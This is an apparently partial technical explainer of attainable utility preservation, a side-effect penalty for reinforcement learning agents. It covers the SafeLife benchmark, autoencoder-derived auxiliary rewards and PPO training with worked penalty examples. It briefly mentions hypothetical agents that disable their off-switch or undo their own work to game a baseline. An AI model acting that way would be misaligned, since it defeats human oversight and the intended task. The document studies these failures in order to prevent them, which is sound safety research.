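# Learning auxiliary value functions for impact penalties in high-dimensional environments

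## The AUP penalty and why tables cannot compute it in large environments

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a method for training artificial agents to do a task without causing needless damage. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Designers usually find it easy to reward what they want, but they can't list everything they don't want. For example, an agent that cleans a dining room should not rearrange the furniture or throw out the post. With AUP, designers instead pick some other goals, which may be unrelated to the task, and reduce the agent's reward whenever an action changes how well it could pursue them.

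Applying such a rule means measuring how well the agent could pursue its auxiliary goals. The first version of AUP stored these measurements as numbers in tables, for toy worlds with a few dozen possible situations. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied the method to a game with billions of possible situations, where neural networks have to estimate the numbers instead.

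### States, actions and values

Suppose a robot has to cross a room as quickly as possible, and a vase stands in the shortest path. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses this example to explain what a side effect is.

A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, which here means where the robot stands and whether the vase is whole. An *action* is something the robot can do in that state, such as stepping left or standing still. Each action leads to a new state, sometimes partly by chance, and gives the robot a number called the *reward*. The robot's reward is 1 for reaching the far side and 0 at every other step. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from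 now by γ^t.

Discounting gives the robot a reason to break the vase. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to get it and 0.84 if it needs 17. If walking round the vase takes two extra steps, the robot gains about 0.02 by going straight through. The reward function has no term for the vase, so even this small gain makes breaking it the better choice for the robot.

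The *Q-function* gives the value of a single choice. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows some policy from then on. If that policy is the best one available, the result is the optimal Q-function, Q\*, and it satisfies a recursive equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, s′. The Q-learning algorithm starts with a guess for the value of each action in each state. After each step, it calculates this sum from the reward and next state the agent just observed, and moves its guess for the action just taken towards the result. When there are few states, the guesses fit in a lookup table with a row for each state and a column for each action. Methods that store values this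 way are called "tabular".

### The penalty

AUP adds a set of *auxiliary reward functions* to the task reward R. They play no part in the task. Each one, R_i, has its own Q-function Q_i, the *auxiliary Q-function*, which measures how much of that reward the agent could collect if it took a given action now and then dropped the task to pursue R_i instead. The agent must also have a *no-op*, an action of doing nothing, written ∅. Turner and colleagues then define the reward on which the agent actually trains as

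$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{i}\big|Q_i^*(s,a) - Q_i^*(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

where |𝓡| is the number of auxiliary rewards and λ, the *penalty coefficient*, sets how heavily the penalty counts. For each auxiliary goal, take the value of the proposed action, subtract the value of doing nothing, and drop the sign. Average over the goals, multiply by λ, and subtract the result from the task reward.

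Suppose the robot is standing next to the vase, γ = 0.99, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step that begins with the vase intact. If the robot does nothing, it can collect that reward forever, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If it walks into the vase, it collects 1 and then nothing. The difference is 99, so even a λ of 0.001 gives a penalty of about 0.1, several times the 0.02 that the robot stood to gain. Stepping aside leaves the auxiliary value at 100, so there is no penalty.

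If the auxiliary reward is instead 1 for every step that begins with the vase broken, smashing it now is worth 99, and doing nothing now and smashing it on the next step is worth 98.01. The difference is less than 1 because the agent can still break the vase after waiting. Smashing the vase therefore incurs a large penalty under the first auxiliary reward and a small one under the second, because the agent can easily break the vase but cannot restore it. More generally, Turner and colleagues prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1, if the agent can reliably get from one state to another and back within k steps each way, the optimal values of the two states differ by at most (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ), whatever the reward function. For k = 1, this bound is 1. If the agent cannot get back, the difference can approach 100 at this discount factor.

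The formula drops the sign of the change, so it penalizes the agent for becoming *more* able to pursue an auxiliary goal as well as less able. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), which introduced the method, penalizes gains with shutdown in mind. An agent that disables its off-switch gains ability to do nearly everything, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. The formula also compares each action with doing nothing *at that step*, rather than with the starting state or with a world in which the agent never acted. Comparing with the starting state would penalize the agent for changes that would have happened anyway, such as the movement of a clock's hands. Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted can give it a reason to undo its own work. If its job is to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, it is penalized for as long as the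 vase survives, because the vase would have broken without it. It therefore has a reason to collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

The 2019 version also divided the penalty by a scaling term, the sum of the auxiliary Q-values for doing nothing, so that the arbitrary size of the auxiliary rewards would not affect the size of the penalty.

The asterisks in the formula denote optimal auxiliary Q-values, which an agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment doesn't have. In practice, a learned Q_i replaces each Q_i\*, so the quality of the penalty depends on how well Q_i approximates Q_i\*.

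### Learning the penalty from tables

Auxiliary rewards can be very good stand-ins in a small enough environment. Turner and colleagues tested the 2019 version of AUP in five gridworlds, where an agent moves one square at a time and has one opportunity to cause one side effect, such as pushing a crate into a corner it cannot be moved out of. For each trial they drew a set of auxiliary reward functions, 30 by default, each assigning every state an independent random number between 0 and 1.

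The agent learned by ordinary Q-learning. After every step, the algorithm used the latest transition (state, action, next state) to update all 30 auxiliary tables, and then a further table for the AUP reward. Q-learning can learn about a goal that the agent isn't pursuing, so 30 goals needed no more experience than one. The agent moved at random for 4,000 episodes. For another 2,000, it took a random action one time in five and otherwise chose the action that looked best under the AUP reward. Each episode lasted at most 20 steps, so training took at most 120,000 steps.

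This was enough for the agent to get the best outcome in four of the five gridworlds, while a plain Q-learner did so in two. The agent failed in the off-switch world, where the harm is delayed and a one-step comparison with doing nothing mostly misses it. Thirty auxiliary rewards were more than it needed, since five were enough. (*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner's later blog post on the 2020 work, puts the number needed for the crate world at more than five.) Five is surprisingly few for goals picked blindly, and the 2019 paper takes this as a sign that the optimal values of different reward functions rise and fall together, so that protecting a few arbitrary goals tends to protect the one the designers intended.

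The tabular method provably converges, even though the agent learns from a reward that keeps changing while the auxiliary tables settle. Q-learning is known to converge for each auxiliary reward, so every auxiliary table eventually gets arbitrarily close to its optimal values. The penalty is a sum of differences between entries in those tables, so it converges too, as does the AUP reward built from it. Once that reward has nearly stopped changing, Q-learning on it approaches the correct limit. The proof makes the usual assumptions that the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace and that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The exploration condition is easy to approximate in an environment with a few dozen states.

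### SafeLife

Turner and colleagues ran their 2020 experiments in a very different world, introduced in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). Wainwright and Eckersley built it at the Partnership on AI because existing tests for side effects were small, hand-made and easy to overfit.

SafeLife runs on the rules of Conway's Game of Life. Every cell of a grid is alive or dead, and the whole grid updates at once. A live cell dies if fewer than two or more than three of its eight neighbours are alive. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. All other cells stay as they are. Some patterns never change, some oscillate, and some grow chaotically from a few live cells. SafeLife adds walls, crates that the agent can push, trees (living cells that never die) and *spawners*, which create new living cells next to themselves at random. The edges wrap, so an agent that leaves on the right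 comes back on the left.

At each step the agent can move one square, create or destroy a living cell next to it, or do nothing. It observes a 25 × 25 window of cells centred on itself, which covers nearly all of the original benchmark's 26 × 26 boards. The eight cells around the agent freeze while it is next to them, so the agent can wreck a moving pattern by walking up to it.

The AUP experiments use two kinds of task. In *append* levels the agent earns reward by making living cells on blue goal squares, and in *prune* levels by removing red cells. Wainwright and Eckersley award three points for each cell created on a goal and one for each red cell removed, and the agent loses the points if its work comes undone. An exit opens once the agent has done enough. Turner and colleagues used one prune task, prune-still-easy, and three append tasks: append-still-easy, append-still (which has more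 green cells), and append-spawn (which has spawners that produce yellow cells throughout the episode).

The green cells represent things the agent should avoid damaging. They form fragile patterns, often right beside where the agent works, and the task reward ignores them. Partnership on AI's *Introducing SafeLife* describes a pruning agent that learned that the easiest way to remove red cells was to disrupt everything. The rules on the public benchmark's page, Partnership on AI's *SafeLife*, reserve the side-effect score for evaluation and require any side-effect penalty to apply to cells of every colour. A penalty for touching only green cells would easily stop the damage, but it would show only that designers can forbid what they have already thought of.

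That score compares the board the agent left behind with the board as it would have been without the agent. For an episode of T steps, the scoring program runs a copy of the starting level for T steps with no agent acting. Spawners can make the final board partly random, so the program runs both boards for another 1,000 steps and records how often a green cell occupies each square. It then computes the earth mover's distance between the two resulting maps, which is the smallest total needed to turn one into the other by moving, adding or deleting green cells. In the original definition, moving a cell d squares contributes tanh(d/5) to the total, which is about 0.2 for one square, 0.76 for five, and never more than 1. Adding or deleting a cell contributes 1.

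A score of zero means that the agent disturbed no green cells. Turner and colleagues give a rule of thumb that each green pattern the agent disturbs adds about 4 to the score. For example, deleting a 2 × 2 block, one of the game's stable patterns, adds 1 for each of its four cells.

### Where the tables run out

According to Turner and colleagues, SafeLife has billions of states. A table needs an entry for every state-action pair, and SafeLife offers at least nine actions (four moves, at least four ways to edit a neighbouring cell, and the no-op). With one billion states, the table for one auxiliary reward would need at least nine billion entries, and tables for the 30 auxiliary rewards used in the gridworlds would need at least 270 billion.

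Filling in the table is a bigger problem than storing it. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) gives the number of samples Q-learning needs to get every entry within a chosen error, which grows in proportion to states times actions. In the worst case, the number of samples grows at least that fast for any method. These results assume an easier setting than SafeLife, because the learner can sample from any state it likes, while a SafeLife agent has to walk to each one. Sampling each of nine billion entries just once would take nine billion steps, and the agents in the 2020 experiments mostly trained for five million in total.

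In SafeLife, a table also fails to provide accurate entries for just the states the agent visits, at least on levels with spawners. Wainwright and Eckersley point out that nearly every state the agent visits on these levels is unique, so each step updates a row that the agent will probably never read again. The convergence proof still holds, but it requires the agent to return to every state infinitely often, which does not happen in practice.

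Relative reachability, the main rival to AUP, is even harder to compute exactly. This penalty, proposed by Krakovna and colleagues, penalizes an agent for making states harder to reach. They define the reachability of state y from state x as the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the best policy takes to get from x to y. The penalty is the average drop in reachability over all states, compared with having done nothing. An exact calculation therefore needs a number for every *pair* of states. Fifty states make 2,500 pairs, but a billion states make a billion billion. Krakovna and colleagues said that the exact measure is not tractable beyond gridworlds and suggested using a set of representative states instead. Turner and colleagues had already argued in 2019 that AUP should scale better because the designer decides how many auxiliary Q-functions there are. In 2020, they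 also mentioned a team that was trying to train reachability-preserving agents in SafeLife, where even append-still-easy was far too hard. This is a second-hand report of unfinished work, so it is weak evidence, but it is consistent with how quickly the number of pairs grows.

When a table would be too large, the standard solution is a neural network that takes the board as input and outputs an estimated Q-value for each action. The network has far fewer parameters than the table has entries, and adjusting them during training on one board also changes the estimates for boards that look similar. The network can therefore give a sensible value for a board that was not in its training data, provided that boards that look similar have similar values.

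The random auxiliary rewards used in 2019 have no pattern for a network to learn, because each state's reward is drawn separately. Two SafeLife boards that differ in a single cell might have rewards of 0.1 and 0.9, and the network could not predict one from the other. It would have to visit billions of boards and memorise the reward for each. This did not matter in the gridworlds, because a table never generalises from one state to another. Turner and colleagues concluded that in SafeLife, Q-functions for such rewards would have "extreme sample complexity". They kept the penalty formula but computed the auxiliary reward from the picture of the board, using a learned encoder.

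## Building an auxiliary reward from a learned encoder

The encoder is one half of a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of neural networks that learn to compress pictures and restore them. Nobody has to label the pictures or mark what is important in them. This suits AUP, which is meant to protect things its designers haven't thought of, but it also means that nobody controls which details the encoder keeps.

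### Variational autoencoders

The encoder takes a picture and outputs Z numbers, the picture's *code*. Z, the *latent dimension*, is much smaller than the number of pixels. The other network, the decoder, takes the code and outputs a picture of the original size. Training adjusts both networks to make the output resemble the input as closely as such a short code allows.

In the variational version, the encoder outputs a mean m and a standard deviation s for each number in the code. The decoder receives a random draw from the normal distribution with that mean and spread. For a picture x with code z, Loaiza-Ganem and Cunningham (2019), in *The continuous Bernoulli*, give the quantity that training tries to maximize as

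$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

where q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution over codes and p(x|z) is the probability that the decoder assigns to the true pixels. The first term is the *reconstruction term*, which is high when the decoder restores the picture well. The second is the *regularising term*. It uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, to compare the encoder's distribution with a standard normal. For a single code number it equals ½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²). If m = 0 and s = 1 for every picture, the term costs nothing, but the code is pure noise. If m = 2 and s = 0.1, the code is informative and costs about 3.8. Training therefore favours a precise code only where it improves the reconstruction by more than it costs.

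Because of the noise, the decoder has to reconstruct the same picture from slightly different codes, so nearby codes come to represent similar pictures. The encoder also usually gives similar pictures similar codes, because small changes in a network's input tend to cause small changes in its output. A reward built from the code therefore has a pattern for a value network to learn, unlike the rewards that Turner and colleagues drew separately for each state in 2019.

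The regularising term also keeps the codes near zero, with a spread of roughly 1, so the reward has a fairly predictable size. This is useful because the 2020 penalty has no scaling term. However, the bound on penalties for reversible actions assumes that the codes stay between 0 and 1, and they do not. If they run from −2 to 2, the bound is four times as large.

### Pixels between 0 and 1

Computing the reconstruction term requires a formula for the probability of each pixel's value. If every pixel is exactly 0 (black) or 1 (white), the usual choice is the Bernoulli distribution. The decoder outputs a number ρ for each pixel, and the probability of the pixel value x is ρ^x(1 − ρ)^(1−x). This is ρ for white and 1 − ρ for black, which add up to 1.

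Grey pixels can take any value in between. Many programs put these values into the same formula anyway, but then the total over all possible values is no longer 1. With ρ = 0.5 it is 0.5, and with ρ = 0.9 it is 0.36. Loaiza-Ganem and Cunningham found this error in influential papers and in the tutorials of popular software libraries. Their *continuous Bernoulli* distribution corrects it with a factor C(ρ) that brings the total back to 1:

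$$p(x|\rho) = C(\rho)\,\rho^{x}(1-\rho)^{1-x}, \qquad C(\rho)=\frac{2\tanh^{-1}(1-2\rho)}{1-2\rho}$$

The factor is 2 at ρ = 0.5, 2.7 at 0.9 and 4.7 at 0.99. Its logarithm enters the reconstruction term as a bonus that grows as ρ approaches 0 or 1. This bonus favours clear blacks and whites, so programs that leave it out produce blurrier pictures.

AUP discards the decoder after training, so the quality of the codes matters more than the sharpness of the reconstructed pictures. Loaiza-Ganem and Cunningham also tested the codes by labelling each test picture according to the 15 training pictures with the nearest codes. The correction made this more accurate on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, accuracy rose only from 42% to 43%, while a different pixel distribution, the beta, reached 47%. The continuous Bernoulli is a sound choice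 for pixel intensities between 0 and 1, but AUP's success probably doesn't depend on it. Turner and colleagues report no comparison with other autoencoders.

### From random play to a trained encoder

To collect pictures for the autoencoder, Turner and colleagues have the agent act uniformly at random for 100,000 steps, split equally among the training levels. With the default eight levels, each supplies 12,500 frames; with 32, each would supply 3,125. For append-spawn, where the agent first practises on append-still-easy, they train the autoencoder on both tasks.

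A rendered frame is 350 × 350 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 367,500 numbers. The agent's window is 25 cells wide, so each cell takes up 14 × 14 pixels. Turner and colleagues shrink the frame by average pooling, which replaces each block of neighbouring pixels with its mean, and then convert the result to intensities. They don't give the block size, but blocks of 14 × 14 would reduce each cell to a single brightness value and the frame to 625 numbers.

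Some information is already lost at this point. If the conversion keeps only brightness, the encoder can't distinguish equally bright cell types of different hues. The agent's policy network doesn't have this problem because it works from SafeLife's internal description of the cells.

The encoder has six hidden layers, which narrow from 512 units to 128, and training uses batches of 64 frames. The text of the paper gives 100 epochs (passes through the data), or about 156,000 updates, while its table of settings gives 50, or about 78,000. Anyone repeating the experiment from the paper alone has to choose between them. The encoder does not change after this phase.

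### Turning codes into rewards

When Z = 1, the default, the encoder outputs a single number, which is the auxiliary reward. When Z is larger, the encoder outputs a list of Z numbers, so Turner and colleagues draw Z random weights between 0 and 1 and use the weighted sum of the list as the reward. In their notation, the reward is R_i = φ_i ∘ E, where E is the encoder and φ_i is the weighted sum (a *linear functional*).

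The table shows this calculation for three invented observations. For the first, the weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.5) give 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−1.0) + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40.

| Observation | Z = 1: code and reward | Z = 3: code | Reward with weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.5) | Reward with weights (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting board | 0.40 | (0.5, −1.0, 0.2) | 0.40 | −0.81 |
| Same board, one green block gone | 0.30 | (0.4, −1.0, 0.9) | 0.67 | −0.68 |
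| Another part of the level | −1.10 | (−1.2, 0.3, 0.2) | −0.83 | 0.19 |

The first set of weights gives the highest reward to the second board, and the second set gives it to the third board. A single encoder with Z = 3 can therefore supply many different goals. With Z = 1 it can supply only one, since a weight would only rescale the reward, so an auxiliary set made from a single such encoder would repeat the same goal.

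Losing the green block lowers the reward in the Z = 1 column and raises it in both Z = 3 columns. Either change can lead to a penalty, because AUP penalizes gains in auxiliary value as well as losses. The auxiliary goal therefore doesn't have to favour intact patterns, as long as losing a pattern changes how well the agent can pursue that goal.

Changing Z also changes the size of the reward. If the code numbers varied independently with a standard deviation of 1, the reward's standard deviation would be about √(Z/3), which is 1.2 at Z = 4 and 4.6 at Z = 64. The same penalty coefficient λ would then penalize much more heavily at Z = 64 than at Z = 1, so comparing values of Z at a fixed λ partly compares penalties of different strengths.

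Turner and colleagues also tried a version with no autoencoder. They drew a random weight between 0 and 1 for each pixel of the shrunken frame and used the weighted sum of the pixels as the reward. For example, a frame of four pixels with intensities (0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.5) and weights (0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.1) has a reward of 0.14 + 0.27 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.51. This *random projection* skips the random exploration phase, and every pixel affects the reward. If the second pixel fell from 0.9 to 0.2, the reward would fall by 0.21.

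A random projection has two weaknesses as a goal. First, all its weights are positive, so it mostly measures how bright the frame is. When there are many pixels, two independently drawn sets of weights have a cosine similarity of about 0.75 (1 would mean that they point in the same direction), so they rank frames in largely the same way. Second, the frame is centred on the agent. When the agent takes a step, every cell in view moves to a different pixel and gets a different weight, so the reward changes even though the board hasn't. The encoder's input shifts in the same way, but the encoder can learn regularities in those shifts during training. On most tasks the random projection prevented less damage than the encoder.

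### The task's own reward as the auxiliary reward

A reviewer of Turner and colleagues' paper asked whether the task reward could also serve as the auxiliary reward. When the team tried this, the agent's return and side effects were about the same as those of an agent trained without a penalty using PPO (proximal policy optimization), the reinforcement learning algorithm they used to train most of their agents. Their explanation was that changes in the agent's ability to earn the task reward did not correlate with side effects.

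The robot and vase example shows why. With the same distances as before (15 steps through the vase, 17 around it) and γ = 0.99, going through is worth 0.860, waiting one step is worth 0.851, and stepping aside is worth 0.843. Before multiplying by λ, the penalty is 0.0086 for smashing the vase and 0.0085 for avoiding it. A penalty based on crossing the room cannot protect the vase, because the robot can cross just as well after breaking it.

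The task reward is an exception to the idea that the optimal values of different reward functions rise and fall together. An auxiliary reward needs to depend, directly or indirectly, on the things that the task reward ignores. A reward computed from the whole frame has a good chance of doing so, because the frame includes the green cells. The evidence is thin, since the team reported the result in two sentences without numbers. The task reward is also especially unlikely to help in SafeLife, because it ignores green cells by design.

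### What the encoder can miss

Another reviewer asked why the rewards should come from a variational autoencoder. The team answered that the encoder provided enough structure to learn the auxiliary Q-function quickly. This is a reason to expect that the reward can be learned, but not that it will respond to damage.

In the comments on Turner and colleagues' forum post, one commenter argued that the method probably can't handle very small changes that matter a great deal, because the autoencoder would miss the detail, the Q-values would barely differ, and the penalty would be tiny. The commenter gave the example of a world with a great many people, where the agent still shouldn't kill one of them. Turner replied that smaller changes are harder to detect, but that he didn't know enough about what the autoencoder was doing to predict more than that.

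The reconstruction term adds up error across the whole frame, which supports the commenter's point. A 2 × 2 green block covers four of the 625 cells in view, or 0.6% of the frame, so a decoder that leaves it out adds very little error. A single step by the agent shifts the whole frame, and a different level changes nearly all of it. If the code is a single number, training can probably reduce the error more by using it to record which level the agent is in, and roughly where, than by recording whether one block is intact. Turner and colleagues speculate that one number may be too few to encode many levels properly, which would make the auxiliary reward noisier and harder to learn.

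Recent work on *world models*, networks that learn to predict an agent's environment, has found the same weakness in much larger codes. *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Jelley and colleagues, 2025) shows a frame from the video game Hollow Knight reconstructed by a trained world model. The background is accurate, but the model fails to reproduce the player and the boss. It encodes each frame as 32 variables with 32 possible values each, so it has far more room than a single number.

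In *R2-Dreamer*, Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of size more directly by shrinking the objects that mattered in five standard control tasks. In one task, they shrank a ball to a twelfth of its original size. Their model, which doesn't reconstruct images, performed about as well as the reconstruction-based DreamerV3 on the standard tasks and substantially better on the versions with smaller objects. The result fits their explanation that large backgrounds dominate a reconstruction loss, although the two models may also differ in other ways that matter for small objects.

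A reconstruction loss can also favour useless information. In *StarWM*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) drew a shape over video backgrounds and moved it to a random position at every step. DreamerV3 encoded each position almost exactly, even though this didn't help predict the next one. When the model had to predict 15 steps ahead without new frames, it lost track of which shape was in the video.

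None of these experiments involves AUP, and SafeLife may be an easier case. Zhang, Jelley and colleagues note that reconstruction works almost perfectly on Atari games, where objects stand out from a simple background. SafeLife looks more like an Atari game than like Hollow Knight. AUP with a one-number encoder also reduced side effects on all four tasks, so the encoder must have captured something relevant. Turner and colleagues list why one number was enough as an open problem.

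The usual remedies would suit AUP poorly because they focus the encoder on the task, while side effects typically damage things the task doesn't depend on. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) weights each pixel by how much covering it up changes the controller's action. *Small Features Matter* (Ikram, Christ and colleagues, 2025) adds a second training objective, predicting the next code, to direct the model towards information about the task. An encoder that concentrated on the task might ignore green cells altogether, and could then miss the same side effects that the task reward misses.

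*StarWM*, one of the newer methods, looks more suitable because by default it decides which parts of a frame to keep without using reward. It favours regions from which it can infer the agent's last action, and regions that stay predictable over time. Green patterns in SafeLife often meet both criteria because they are stable until the agent destroys them. Whether such an encoder would improve AUP is untested.

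Turner thought distance would be a bigger problem than size. If a free-roaming robot has a large effect on something a mile away, that effect may not change any of its auxiliary values. SafeLife hardly tests this, since the agent's window covers nearly the whole board on levels the size of those in the original benchmark.

The encoder also depends on what the random agent happened to do. In SafeLife, a random agent can probably reach most places. If four of its nine actions are moves, it makes about 440 moves in 1,000 steps. Without walls, those moves would typically take it about 21 squares from its starting point, and no square on a 26 × 26 board with wrapped edges is more than 13 rows or columns away.

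Reaching the right *boards* is harder. A random agent constantly creates and destroys cells, so its frames contain plenty of damage, but it seldom builds a stable pattern on the blue goal squares or clears a level of red cells. A trained agent routinely does both, and the encoder was trained on few of the boards that result. Turner and colleagues report results for only one amount of exploration, so their results don't show how much this matters.

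Outside a game, random exploration could itself do the damage that AUP is meant to prevent. One reviewer doubted that a long period of random exploration would be practical in more realistic environments. For example, a household robot would probably break a few vases if it acted at random for 100,000 steps before the penalty was in place.

### Comparing codes instead of Q-values

If the encoder already responds to changes on the board, the auxiliary Q-network might be unnecessary. A commenter on the forum post wanted to know how much of the work the encoder was doing, and asked whether the team had tried a discount factor of zero for the auxiliary Q-functions. Turner answered that the penalty would vanish. The auxiliary reward depends only on the current state, so it is the same whichever action the agent takes, and it cancels out:

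$$\big|Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,\varnothing)\big| = \gamma\,\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s'_a)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s'_\varnothing)\big]\Big|$$

Here V\* is the value of a state when the agent acts optimally from then on, s′_a is the state that follows action a, and s′_∅ is the state that follows doing nothing. At γ = 0 the right-hand side is zero for every action.

The commenter had been thinking of a reward that depends on the *next* state, and suggested testing a different penalty that replaces the difference in Q-values with the difference between the codes of the two next states, |E(s′_a) − E(s′_∅)|. This would avoid the million steps of training needed for an auxiliary Q-network. If it worked as well as AUP, that would suggest AUP's performance comes from the encoder rather than from the agent's ability to pursue goals.

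Comparing codes is likely to work less well than comparing Q-values, because the codes of the next two states don't show whether the agent can undo a change. Suppose the current board has a code of 0.40, the highest the agent can reach, and that pushing a crate or destroying a green block would each lower the code to 0.10. Comparing codes gives both actions a penalty of 0.30. With Q-values and γ = 0.99, the penalties differ. If the agent can put the crate back so that the code is low for only five steps, pushing it lowers the auxiliary value by about 1.5. Destroying the green block lowers it by about 30, because the agent can't restore the block.

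The commenter also pointed out that comparing codes after a single step would miss damage that spreads. Removing one cell from a Game of Life pattern may change little at first but destroy the whole pattern several steps later. Another commenter proposed letting the game run on after each option, with the agent doing nothing, and comparing the codes at the end. This would catch delayed damage, but it requires a simulator or a learned model of the environment, and it still wouldn't distinguish a crate that the agent can move back from one stuck in a corner. Nobody in the discussion reported trying either version, so how much of AUP's success is due to the encoder alone is still unknown.

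## Training the auxiliary Q-network and applying the penalty

To compare Q-values rather than codes, AUP needs a network that predicts how much encoder reward the agent could collect after each possible action. Turner and colleagues train this network first, then stop updating it and use its predictions to calculate penalties while a second agent learns the task.

### The order of training

An AUP run in SafeLife normally takes five million steps, the same number as a run without a penalty. The first 100,000 steps are random exploration, which supplies the images used to train the encoder. For the next million, an auxiliary agent trains with the encoder's output as its only reward, so it gets no reward for filling goal squares or removing red cells. Turner and colleagues then freeze its Q-network. For the last 3.9 million steps, a new agent trains on R_AUP, the task reward minus the penalty.

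The schedule varies slightly between tasks. On append-still, every agent gets an extra million steps. For append-spawn, the auxiliary network, like the encoder, trains on append-still-easy. The new agent then trains for two million steps on append-still-easy and the remaining 1.9 million on append-spawn. The random projection has no encoder to train, so its new agent gets four million steps.

In the gridworlds, the same steps could update all the tables. PPO can't share experience this way because it learns from actions its current policy has just chosen. Steps taken by an agent filling goal squares are therefore of little use for learning to pursue the encoder reward, so each auxiliary reward needs its own million steps of training.

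Freezing the network makes the second agent's problem more stable. For a given λ, an action in a given state receives the same penalty throughout training, whereas in the gridworlds the penalty kept changing as the tables improved. However, freezing also preserves any errors in the network.

The paper's text is a better guide for reimplementing the method than its pseudocode. Taken literally, the pseudocode has an outer loop that repeats both agents' training 4.9 million times. It also adds the task reward to R_AUP, which already includes that reward.

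### PPO and its critic

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes PPO as one of the most widely used algorithms for controlling robots and virtual characters. PPO trains a policy, which gives each action a probability, and a *critic*, which estimates V(s), the discounted reward the agent will collect from state s if it keeps following its current policy.

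The critic is used to estimate an action's *advantage*, which is how much better the action turned out than predicted. In its simplest form, the advantage is r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the reward the agent just received, V is the critic's value estimate, and s and s′ are the current and next states. Suppose the critic values the current state at 12.0, and the agent receives a reward of 0.5 and reaches a state valued at 12.3. With γ = 0.97, the advantage is 0.5 + 0.97 × 12.3 − 12.0 = 0.43, so the action turned out slightly better than predicted.

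PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely, but it limits how far each round of training can go. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, define the quantity to maximize as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(uA,\ \mathrm{clip}(u,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\big]$$

where A is the advantage, u is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" replaces any value outside the range with the nearest end of the range. Turner and colleagues use ε = 0.2. If an action has a positive advantage and an old probability of 0.20, raising its probability beyond 0.24 earns nothing more in that round.

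PPO reuses each batch of experience several times, and without the limit these repeated updates can ruin the policy. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The algorithm averaged 0.82 with the limit set at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit.

The AUP penalty compares the value of the agent's chosen action with the value of doing nothing (the no-op). An ordinary critic outputs only a single value for the current state, so using one to compute the penalty would require simulating a step that the agent never took. Turner and colleagues therefore change the auxiliary agent's critic into a Q-function, which gives a value for each action in the current state. The training program can then look up both values without simulating anything.

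Turner and colleagues don't give the formula for training these values. A reviewer complained that the submitted version described neither the actor-critic model (the policy and critic together) nor the full training objective, and the published version adds a table of settings but no formula. PPO normally trains its critic to reduce the squared error between its estimate and a target calculated from the rewards that followed. The simplest reading is that the Q-function is trained the same way, with each step correcting the value of the action just taken. The values would then estimate the reward the auxiliary agent collects under its own policy, which may be less than the best possible.

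### Calculating a penalty

Suppose the second agent stands between a blue goal square and a green cell, and the frozen network gives a value of 12.0 for doing nothing and 5.0 for destroying the green cell. The difference is |5.0 − 12.0| = 7.0, so with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.7. Destroying a green cell earns no task reward, so the agent receives 0 − 0.7 = −0.7.

The table repeats the calculation for other actions, at the lowest and highest values of λ used in training. The Q-values are invented, but the reward of 3 for a cell on a goal square comes from Wainwright and Eckersley.

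| Action | Q-value | Difference from no-op | Task reward | R_AUP at λ = 0.001 | R_AUP at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Create a cell on the goal square | 11.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.9995 | 2.95 |
| Step away | 12.4 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.0004 | −0.04 |
| Destroy the green cell | 5.0 | 7.0 | 0 | −0.007 | −0.7 |

At λ = 0.1, the penalty is large enough to change the agent's route. Suppose the green cell blocks the way to another nearby goal square, and walking around it takes four extra steps. The delay lowers the agent's discounted return by at most 3 × (1 − 0.97⁴) = 0.34, and the four extra moves, at a penalty of 0.04 each, lower it by about another 0.15. The detour therefore lowers the return by less than the 0.7 penalty for destroying the cell. At λ = 0.001, that penalty is only 0.007, so the agent gets a higher return by going straight through.

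After the policy chooses an action, the training program calculates the penalty for that action and subtracts it from the reward. PPO then adjusts the policy as it would for any other reward. After training, the policy runs without the auxiliary network.

### Raising λ gradually

During the second agent's training, λ rises in a straight line from 0.001 to a final value, which is 0.1 by default. After t million of the 3.9 million steps,

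$$\lambda = 0.001 + 0.099 \times \frac{t}{3.9}$$

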